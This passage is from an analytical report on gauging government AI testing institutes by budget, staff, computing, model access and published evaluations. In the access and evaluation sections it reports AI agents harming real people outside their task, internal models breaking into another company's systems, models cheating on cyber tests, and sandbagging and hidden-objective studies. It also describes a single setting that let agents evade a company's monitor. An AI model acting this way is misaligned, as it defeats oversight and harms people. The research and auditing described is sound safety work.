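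CFG's survey can be misread in a similar way. Its summary table lists £100 million and "funding secured until 2030" for the UK institute, which suggests that the £100 million had to last until then. According to the text, the £100 million was an initial investment, and the government also promised to maintain the institute's 2024/25 level of funding every year to 2030. Spreading the £100 million over six years would give a budget of about £17 million a year, roughly a quarter of what the institute reports.

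These choices change the comparison between the two countries, even when every figure is stated correctly. The Associated Press puts the US centre's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million into $161 million. At that rate the £60 million average is about $80 million, which is consistent with the one-eighth figure. Counting the loan would raise the ratio to nearly a fifth. Leaving out the loan and spreading the new British money over three years would lower it to about a thirteenth.

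Spending is the funding stage that matters most for capacity, and audited accounts are the best source for it, but they are published late. DSIT published its accounts for the year to March 2026 in mid-July, so a comparison based on them describes a team as it was several months to more than a year earlier. Accounts can also include an institute's spending in a department's total without listing it separately. A ranking could reasonably use allocated money for the current year and use spent money to check how reliable past allocations were.

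### Company credits

Some of the largest sums in recent announcements are contributions in kind. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit body. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as having up to £300 million in backing. The government is providing £100 million. OpenAI is contributing £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is contributing up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash and that the government did not say over what period it would provide its own £100 million.

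A model credit lets the recipient use a company's AI models without paying, up to a certain value. It can only be spent on that company's products, so it cannot cover salaries or rent. The company also values the gift at prices it sets itself. If running the models costs the company 40p for every £1 it charges, a £100 million credit costs it £40 million if the recipient uses it all, and less otherwise.

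Credits still have value to testers, who have to pay for model use anyway. A sensible rule is to count them at no more than the recipient would otherwise have spent on the same thing. Suppose an institute planned to spend £3 million a year on a company's models, and the company gives it £20 million in credits each year. The gift frees up £3 million in cash annually. The other £17 million in credits allows extra work that the institute did not think worth buying at full price. That work may be useful, but adding £20 million to the budget would overstate the institute's gain.

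An institute that relies on a developer's credits may also be less independent. It would lose part of its testing budget if the relationship deteriorated, so it might soften a finding. The Biosecurity Lab has less of this problem because it will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, not test AI models. This may greatly benefit public health, but it doesn't directly improve the country's ability to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

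The lab was part of a larger package, and the package's total is an even poorer measure of evaluator funding. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts it at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Besides biosecurity, the package includes £70 million for finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure, £60 million for cyber defence and £60 million for investing in British AI companies. The UK institute gets £120 million, and £40 million goes to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Together, these two amounts are less than a quarter of the total.

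That month, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also promised British researchers $50 million of computing a year for five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The computing is for work on the safety and security of AI agents, and its stated yearly value is more than half the UK institute's annual budget. It will go to university laboratories, so it increases capacity in Britain but barely changes the government's ability to get a particular model tested.

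### What a budget buys

Estimating how many evaluators a budget can fund requires knowing how much each one costs. IFP built the most detailed public model of these costs for the US centre. It spoke to members of leading evaluation organisations, listed the tasks that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre, and estimated the staff needed for each. It then compared its staffing estimates with institutions such as the UK institute and priced two versions of the centre.

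The limited version would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and write baseline standards. The equipped version, at $84 million, could do everything in the plan. It would run a wider set of tests more often, work with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI projects and help set up a centre through which banks, utilities and other companies warn each other of AI-enabled attacks. About three-quarters of the $52 million that IFP assigns to specific tasks in the equipped version is for developing standards, developing and running tests, and monitoring the field.

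The price per person starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. IFP multiplies it by 1.8, based on the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries at the centre's parent agency, which gives about $350,000. It then adds 10% to the staff bill for other overhead. On that larger sum it allows another 10% for outside contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The budget is therefore

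staff cost × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = staff cost × 1.298

Dividing $10 million by $350,000 gives about 28 people. Dividing the budget by 1.298 first leaves $7.7 million for staff, enough for 22. The same calculation for the other budgets gives the figures below.

| Annual budget | People, by simple division | People, after allowances | Computing allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 28 | 22 | $0.7 million |
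| $15 million | 42 | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $26 million (limited version) | 74 | 57 | $1.8 million |
| $84 million (equipped version) | 240 | 185 | $5.7 million |

IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, so a team of 22 would include about 19 or 20 technical people. Some of them would work on standards or with industry rather than as evaluators. The team is small for a country that has most of the world's frontier laboratories.

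IFP's model is rough because it applies the same salary to everybody, which IFP acknowledges is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. A centre that had to compete with AI companies for experienced people would get fewer of them for its money. But much of the early work is building tests that can then run for years, so some staff could later move to other tasks. IFP wants Congress to give the centre more money, and its $84 million estimate covers an ambitious list of duties. Even so, the estimate is not extravagant compared with the roughly $80 million that Britain already spends on its institute, the one comparable body.

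The model needs adjusting before it is applied to other countries. An engineer in Delhi or Seoul costs less than one in Washington, so converting budgets at market exchange rates would make India's and South Korea's institutes look smaller than they are. The model also can't be used in reverse to estimate pay from a budget and headcount. Dividing the UK institute's £66 million budget by its 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, but the budget also has to cover policy and operations teams, computing and at least some of the more than £15 million the institute offers in research grants.

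### Computing for tests

IFP's 8% for computing may be the weakest number in its model, because the amount of computing used in a test affects the result. AI models often respond differently to the same request, so a tester who tries a task once may see a failure where a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 2% of attempts. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A tester who stopped at 10 would probably report that the model could not complete the step.

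Suppose the institute has 200 tasks of this kind and each attempt costs $50. Ten attempts at every task would cost $100,000, and 100 attempts would cost $1 million. The $10 million centre has many models to test and about $680,000 a year for computing. That whole budget would pay for about two-thirds of the 100-attempt test on one model.

Besides repeating a task, testers can use a larger budget to let a model work on a problem for longer or to give it better tools. IFP notes that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps, so evaluators have to experiment to find the scaffolding that brings out the model's full ability. They then have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Two institutes can run the same published test on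 the same model and reach different conclusions because one stopped earlier. A test result is much easier to interpret if the institute states how many attempts it made, how long it let each one run and what the whole test cost.

Governments can provide computing power directly as well as pay for it. The UK institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the national AI Research Resource and the programme for an even larger supercomputer. Britain's public computing includes Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025. The £1.5 billion is the value of the whole shared programme, so it doesn't show how much computing the institute receives. The supercomputer counts in the general rankings likewise don't show how much computing is available for safety research.

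A better indicator would be the number of processor-hours that safety researchers used in a year, broken down into government testers, universities and others. The operators of public machines already record who uses them, so the data should exist, although somebody would need to label the safety projects. Waiting times would also be informative, because a university group that waits nine months for its hours can do useful long-term research but can't help test a model that is coming out next week.

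Public machines also cannot run every model, because running a model requires its weights, and the developers of most leading models keep those private. Testers usually have to use these models on the developer's computers and pay with money or credits. A country could own one of the world's fastest supercomputers and still be unable to afford a thorough test of a closed model, so public computing power and funding for access to companies' models should be listed separately.

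### When AI does part of the work

It is becoming less reasonable to assume that a team of 50 can do roughly half as much as a team of 100 with similar skills, because AI systems now write code, run experiments and read through results for the people who direct them. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 230 working days that comes to about $550,000 a year, more than one and a half times what IFP allows for employing a technical specialist.

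The computing allowance in IFP's model is about $31,000 per employee per year, or $134 per working day, and it has to cover both the tests and any help from AI. OpenAI's median researcher uses about 18 times as much. If the US centre gave its staff as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses, at list prices, each person would cost about $900,000, and $10 million would pay for 11 of them, leaving nothing for contracts or other overhead.

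Two invented countries with the same budget show what this does to a ranking by headcount.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 100 | 40 |
| Cost of employing each | $350,000 | $350,000 |
| AI use per evaluator | $30,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $38 million | $38 million |

Country A has two and a half times as many evaluators. Whether it would find more flaws depends on how much of an evaluator's work AI can do well, which varies by task and changes with every generation of models. Writing test code and sorting through transcripts are obvious candidates for automation. It is much less clear that a government should let an AI system decide what to look for or whether a suspicious result is a real danger. A system closely related to the model under test may also have the same blind spots.

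OpenAI's figure is not a target for governments. The company does not pay list price for its own models, its researchers mostly build AI systems rather than test them for a government, and high spending doesn't prove good results. Prices also change quickly, so $600,000 of AI use may buy far more work next year than it does now. But the gap between $2,400 and $134 a day is too large for these reservations to explain. Companies are giving their researchers more AI use than salary-based public budgets allow for, so a government could keep the same number of evaluators and still fall steadily behind the people whose models it tests.

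Headcount still usefully measures how many people can exercise judgement, particularly when several models come out in the same month or an evaluator has to explain a finding to a minister. It should appear alongside each evaluator's annual budget for AI and other computing.

### How these inputs do on the three tests

Of these inputs, the number of filled technical posts probably tracks capacity best. It rises when an institute hires people who can test models and falls when they leave, whereas the budget may not change for a year or more. However, it doesn't show the loss of quality when beginners replace experienced evaluators. Too little computing power prevents good testers from finding what they are looking for, but once an institute has enough, more helps only if it has people who can use it well.

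Within each category, some indicators are much easier to inflate than others. An institute can easily pad a headcount based on job titles, but padding becomes more expensive if the institute must also publish pay bands. To pass off a policy adviser as an evaluator, it would then have to pay the adviser a specialist's salary or report paying specialists an adviser's salary. The easiest ways to inflate a funding figure are to announce several years' funding as one sum, announce it again in the next budget, and count companies' computing credits at list price. Audited spending is resistant to all of these because it counts only money actually spent, though some of that money may have been wasted.

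The worst problem is that the figures are hard to compare. The British financial year begins in April and the American one in October, institutes define technical staff differently, and the figures for many countries are for a setup grant from years ago. Institutes and their parent ministries have nearly all the missing data in their payroll records and accounts. AI companies have the same kind of data on their own safety staff but less reason to release it, so totals for located capacity will remain estimates.

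An institute could fix much of this by publishing one page a year. The page would list the number of filled evaluator posts in full-time equivalents on a fixed date, the number of secondees and who sent them, departures over the past 12 months, money spent, and computing used, with cash and credits on separate lines. An attacker could not use these figures to learn how a test works. An institute that considers even its staffing too sensitive could give ranges, such as 20 to 40 evaluators, which would still distinguish a team that can test several frontier models at once from one that would struggle with a single release.

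## Access to the models that need testing

A government can hire evaluators and buy computing power, but it usually has to ask a company for the model. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved far better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. The agency's experts therefore could not try the model on the kinds of systems they protect.

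To judge whether a new model is dangerous, an institute needs access to the model itself, in a form that allows serious tests, and enough time to run them. The developer's own test report is a poor substitute because it is not independent.

### A scale of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. The scale below mainly ranks access to the model.

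| Level | What evaluators can use | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | Other people's reports | Nothing at first hand |
| 1. Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | How the product treats ordinary users, and how easily they can get round the safeguards |
| 2. Early access | The same model before release | The same things, while the developer can still fix them |
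| 3. Safeguards removed | A version that does not refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| 4. Reasoning and fine-tuning | The model's written reasoning, and the option of training it further | Whether a poor result reflects inability or concealment |
| 5. Weights and training information | The model's internal workings, its training data and the developer's own test results | Whether the model has abilities or aims that its answers do not show, and where they came from |
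| 6. Inside the company | Models in internal use, monitoring systems, staff and records | Whether the company controls models it has not released |

When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, an evaluator with only the public interface learns that its safeguards worked that time, but not whether it could have given a correct answer. Companies also limit how many requests a user can send, which may leave evaluators with too few attempts for a reliable estimate.

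Testers need a version of a model without safeguards to measure what the model could do for a determined attacker. The developer can supply a version that was never trained to refuse requests, and can switch off the separate filters that screen questions and answers.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators who can read it have a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task or chose not to. Evaluators can also find out by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on examples they choose. If a handful of correct answers is enough to make the model succeed, it probably had the ability already.

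Evaluators with access to a model's weights can observe and alter its internal calculations. They can also calculate how small changes inside the model would affect its answers, which lets a computer search systematically for ways to break the safeguards. A developer can provide this access on its own machines, letting evaluators run any process while preventing them from copying the model. However, as of January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried this level of access on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private.

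Access inside the company matters because developers use their strongest models in their own work, sometimes long before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts to let outsiders examine this internal use. In March 2026 an employee of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. METR thought that someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably not have noticed this.

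A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into another company's systems. They could interview staff and study about 1,300 transcripts, but they could not query the model involved. Their AI-assisted analysis also cost about $400,000, more than half the annual computing budget of a $10 million institute under IFP's cost model.

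### Whether more access changes the findings

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers will miss important flaws. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so they will probably miss a dangerous behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger phrase. They also can't study the parts of a system separately, for instance to find out whether the model itself is safe or a filter is hiding its worst answers. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

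*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires, at a minimum, the ability to send a model prompts and see its answers. Such tests show how the actual system behaves, work on any design and expose fewer of the developer's secrets. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since the minimum may still be too little when the stakes are high. Experiments are a better guide to how much access beyond that minimum helps.

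*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) is the best-known experiment on how access affects testing. The researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of pleasing the automated system that scored its answers during training, even where that system was wrong. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not. However, the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the training data contained direct clues that a real developer's data might not.

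Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a larger scale in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
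|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that starts the model's answer for it, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text, also with a second AI writing prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal workings to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not need the weights but needed more control over the model than an ordinary chat window offers. Tools that inspect or alter a model's internal workings helped with some models but made little difference or even did harm with others. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes underused a tool or could not tell useful evidence from noise. The agent ran on a fairly small AI model, so expert humans might have made better use of the weights. Even the best tools were much less useful on models that had learned their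 behaviour from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing.

Fine-tuning has firmer support as a response to sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between researchers from the UK institute and elsewhere. One team trained models, some of them to sandbag, and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. The second team did somewhat better once it could train the models, but it still got most of them wrong. However, fine-tuning on one correct example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at revealing what a model could do than at proving that the model had been hiding it.

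These experiments suggest that testers gain a lot from moving beyond chat to fuller control and fine-tuning, and that weights are much more useful to a team that has practised using them. An institute that has never studied a model's internal workings may learn little from a week with the weights.

### Arrangements in Britain, the United States and the European Union

The UK institute tests models before release because developers give it access. DSIT reported in July 2026 that it had secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, and the institute promises recruits "priority access to top models" on its website. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, states that the institute's tests found many vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fixed before release. The answer comes from the department that runs the institute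 and does not list the vulnerabilities, but early access is meant to lead to such fixes.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model. Giving it that power would require legislation. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it aims to contribute to technical standards and good practice without seeking to mandate requirements.

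The US centre also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced three more in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. These three provide for tests before release and in classified settings. Developers frequently give the centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the centre has evaluated some models that remain unreleased.

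The American government has far more influence over American companies than the British government does, although the British and American arrangements have much the same legal footing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its public release, citing national security. A developer that knows its government can do this has good reason to cooperate with the government's testers.

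The European Union has the clearest legal right to access models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, so it is less useful for examining a model still in development. The Commission also needs staff who can use the access, and its AI Office was slow to fill its senior technical posts in 2024.

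A separate EU code of practice for the outside evaluators that companies bring in describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think that even the lowest standard in the code probably requires access to visible reasoning and to model versions without safeguards. They found no developer that had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days, and some had given far fewer. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

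A team of ten can do 200 person-days of work in 20 working days but only 50 in five. With five days, evaluators can run the tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Besides causing delay, longer access can leave results out of date, because developers keep changing a model until they release it. The UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview before release and then received a newer version, so its first results did not cover the latest version.

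### An agreement that stopped producing models

In September 2026, Britain's agreements did not give it access to several of the most important models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, offering it only to certain American organisations.

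Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, writes that the request covered these models and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

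Britain had agreements with the major developers in July, and nothing suggests that anyone cancelled them in September, but a foreign government's request was enough to stop the models from arriving. A ranking that counted signed agreements would have missed this loss of access.

An agreement can also be of little use even without a political dispute. It may let the developer choose which models to submit, set no minimum time for testing, or forbid the institute to publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings are published. A government that signed an agreement with all these terms could still truthfully announce that it had secured access.

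Sometimes the obstacle is on the institute's side. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its security. It could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October. So for part of September, it could not have run its riskiest cyber tests on the missing models even if it had received them.

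### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer and little influence over a foreign one. The EU can partly make up for this with the size of its market, since few companies would give up European customers to avoid an evaluation. A country of five million people has too small a market to do the same. It can ask for a voluntary agreement, rely on findings that larger institutes share, or test models through the public interface with the same access as any other customer.

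Even access through the public interface isn't guaranteed. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. While such an order is in force, even skilled foreign testers have no direct access to those models.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main alternative to closed models. An institute in Nairobi can fine-tune such a model, remove its safeguards and study its internal workings without asking permission. It may therefore have deeper access to a leading Chinese open-weight model than the UK institute has to the best closed ones, although the developer may keep the training data private.

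How useful open-weight models are for safety research depends partly on how far they lag behind closed models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute gave the models 70 short cyber tasks and some longer simulated attacks, then looked for earlier closed models that had performed about as well. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from that February. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025.

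Other measurements of the gap between open and closed models give different results. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* puts the average at three months on a general index of ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Tests with private questions are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public ones, deliberately or by accident.

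Even a lag of a few months can leave out the most important developments. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the UK institute had seen. An institute limited to open-weight models in June would have had nothing comparable to test. The UK institute warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

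Open-weight models are excellent for training evaluators and developing methods, and they show what models of roughly the same ability can do. Their more basic limit is that an institute cannot use them to find out whether a particular closed model deceives its testers or has weak safeguards, since these depend on how the closed model's developer trained it.

### Independent researchers

Developers decide how much access outside testers get, and they usually give university groups and small non-profits less than they give governments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes many of these groups as relying on public interfaces or on short periods of access that rarely start more than a few weeks before launch. It cites the tests by the US and UK bodies as examples of deeper access.

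Independent researchers also face legal risks that a government institute mostly avoids if it has an agreement with the company. A company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to try. Suppose a group in Brazil wants to know whether a chatbot gives more help with nerve agents in Portuguese than in English. The company's automatic checks could close the group's account halfway through the study, and the researchers might decide not to publish in case the company sued.

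In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts for doing the research. A government could go further by protecting such work in law, so that the protection would not depend on each company's policy. One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register projects and report dangerous findings privately would make that harder, but it would also add work for honest researchers.

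Evaluators who work inside a company need other protections. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that these evaluators keep editorial control of their reports, with the developer having only a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluators should also state whether the removals affect their conclusions. Courts can order evaluators to hand over their records, so a company that lets them in could create evidence for lawsuits against itself, a risk it would avoid by refusing. Legal protection for evaluations, or a duty on all developers to allow them, would reduce the disadvantage of letting evaluators in.

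### Recording access

A useful access indicator needs five entries for each testing body and developer:

- the level of access reached for each major release
- the number of working days of testing before release
- the share of major releases tested before release
- the legal footing: goodwill, a signed agreement or a power in law
- the right to publish: freely, after the developer removes sensitive details, only with its consent, or not at all

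Whoever compiles the ranking should decide which releases are major, because an institute could otherwise leave out the ones it missed. The entries should include only tests that the body ran, so a model that arrives during a pause in testing doesn't count. They should also name the testing body, because one part of a government may have a model while another lacks it, as the American cybersecurity agency's experience with Mythos shows.

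The levels can be averaged over releases:

average level = sum of the levels reached ÷ number of major releases

A model counts as 1 if the body can test it only after public release, and as 0 if the body cannot use it at all. The table applies the indicator to one British and one American arrangement.

| Entry | UK institute and Anthropic, September 2026 | US centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, since May 2026 |
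|---|---|---|
| Level reached | 0 for Mythos 5.1, 1 for Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 3 |
| Working days before release | 0 | Not announced |
| Major releases tested before release | 0 of 2 | Not announced |
| Legal footing | Voluntary | Signed voluntary agreements |
| Right to publish | Has published some earlier results; conditions unclear | Not announced |
| Average level | 0.5 | Between 1 and 3 |

The British score is much lower than the institute would have earned at better times. In 2025 Anthropic let the institute test several versions of the company's safety filters, which is roughly level 3. If Anthropic made eight major releases in a year and the institute reached level 3 on the other six, the yearly average would be (6 × 3 + 0 + 1) ÷ 8, or about 2.4, which would mostly hide the bad month. The longest interruption should therefore appear beside the average.

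The American range is wide because NIST announced what its testers may receive but not how often they receive it. The centre would score 3 if it tested every major release without its safeguards, but only 1, the same as any customer, if it tested none before release.

### How far to trust the indicator

A higher level of access generally lets evaluators find more, so the indicator tracks an important part of capacity. It tracks it unevenly, because moving from early access to a version without safeguards may be worth more to one team than moving from fine-tuning to weights. The average treats all steps as equal, which is convenient but has no scientific basis. Access also depends on politics and location. In September 2026, the UK institute's evaluators became less able to answer the question their government would have asked them, although they were no less skilled than before.

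The number of agreements is easy to inflate because a minister can sign one quickly. Days of testing and the share of major releases tested are much harder to fake because a developer has to hand over real models on time. A government could still pad its record by signing up minor developers, so the list of major releases should concentrate on frontier models. A developer could also help a friendly government by submitting an early version that differs greatly from the final one, so the record should state which version the evaluators tested.

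This indicator is currently weakest for comparing countries. Developers and institutes both know when access began, what it included and when it ended, but they publish these details irregularly. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that some companies, including Google DeepMind, don't usually name the outside organisations that test their models. The Future of Life Institute's survey of developers includes six questions on outside testing before release, and five of the nine companies in its 2026 index responded to the survey. If developers and institutes each published the dates and levels of access for every major release, anyone could compare the two records, and neither could easily exaggerate without the other's help.

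## Published evaluations and tests of evaluators' skill

An institute can have good staff, enough computing power and early access to every major model and still find nothing, so the easiest check is to look at what it produces. The UK institute tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's interim director, puts the total at more than 30 by December 2025 in *Our 2025 year in review*.

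These totals don't reflect most of the institute's growth. Even if the true total was 35, the institute tested 19 models in its second year, only three more than in its first. Yet its technical team grew from a little over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people by July 2026. Much of the extra effort probably went into testing each model more thoroughly and into other research, neither of which increases the number of models tested.

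### What a count of tests leaves out

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes evaluation methods that differ greatly in cost. In the least expensive, software marks a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In the most expensive, researchers recruit people and measure how much a model helps them. In one such study, people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in a laboratory. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet. A question set can run overnight and a study with volunteers can take months, but an institute that has done either can say it has tested a model.

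The British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran a fairly shallow joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and were open about its limits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's hosting arrangements restricted the testers to a selection of their cyber tests. Kimi K3's overall cyber score came from a single set of 41 tasks, while other models' scores came from more tasks and covered more kinds of cyber skill. Kimi K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network ten times, reaching step 17 on average and completing the attack once. If the testers had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing that success.

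The US centre's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, went further. CAISI (2026), issued under the centre's name at the time, covers general ability, cyber skills, biological questions and resistance to attempts to hijack the model. The full version has 21 pages, including appendices on methods. A count of models tested would give these two assessments equal weight, even though the second went further.

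### Reports, repairs and reused software

Counting reports has a similar problem, because a count gives every post equal weight. The July 2026 blog posts listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* include the Kimi K3 results, a study that found models cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability tests, and a note on a meeting in Seoul.

Even a substantial report may be hard for outsiders to check. The Trends Report draws on two years of tests and shows, for example, that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The institute described trends rather than comparing named models, and it withheld the details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse. Both choices are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from using the report to check the institute's verdict on a particular model.

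The number of vulnerabilities found and fixed is closer to what matters, provided everyone counts them the same way. Beaumont mentions "dozens" from tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 from an exercise on AI agents with the security company Grey Swan. The larger figure is probably a count of individual successful attacks, many of which may exploit the same weakness. Adding the two figures would make the biological work look negligible, even though one general method of defeating a model's biological safeguards could be more dangerous than thousands of minor failures.

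The number of flaws testers report also depends on how well developers protect their models. The UK institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. If safeguards keep improving at a similar rate, equally skilled testers will report fewer flaws each year. A useful record would therefore include the hours spent finding each flaw.

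Developers' documents offer a partial check on these claims. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre. This is some evidence that the UK institute found more, though the US centre may have reported findings that the companies did not publish. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had earlier said its work with the US centre produced insights into two new vulnerabilities.

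Evaluators also produce software that other testers adopt. The UK institute released Inspect, its free testing software, in 2024. It later added tools for containing AI agents during tests, testing cyber skills and studying how to control models that misbehave. Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. The number of other organisations that publish tests run with Inspect would be a better measure of adoption than downloads, because automated systems can download the same package thousands of times. Still, widely used software mainly shows that an institute has good engineers, who may or may not be good at finding flaws.

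The rarest and most valuable output is a finding that changes a release or a policy, but it is easy to credit the wrong people for the change. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, a few days after the US centre seems to have tested the model. According to Transformer, the decision came out of a struggle among people who could influence the president, and the centre's results had little apparent effect. A simple scorecard might still record this as a successful evaluation.

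| Output | Easy way to inflate it | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Run one automatic question set on many minor models | Frontier models tested, with the methods and working days for each |
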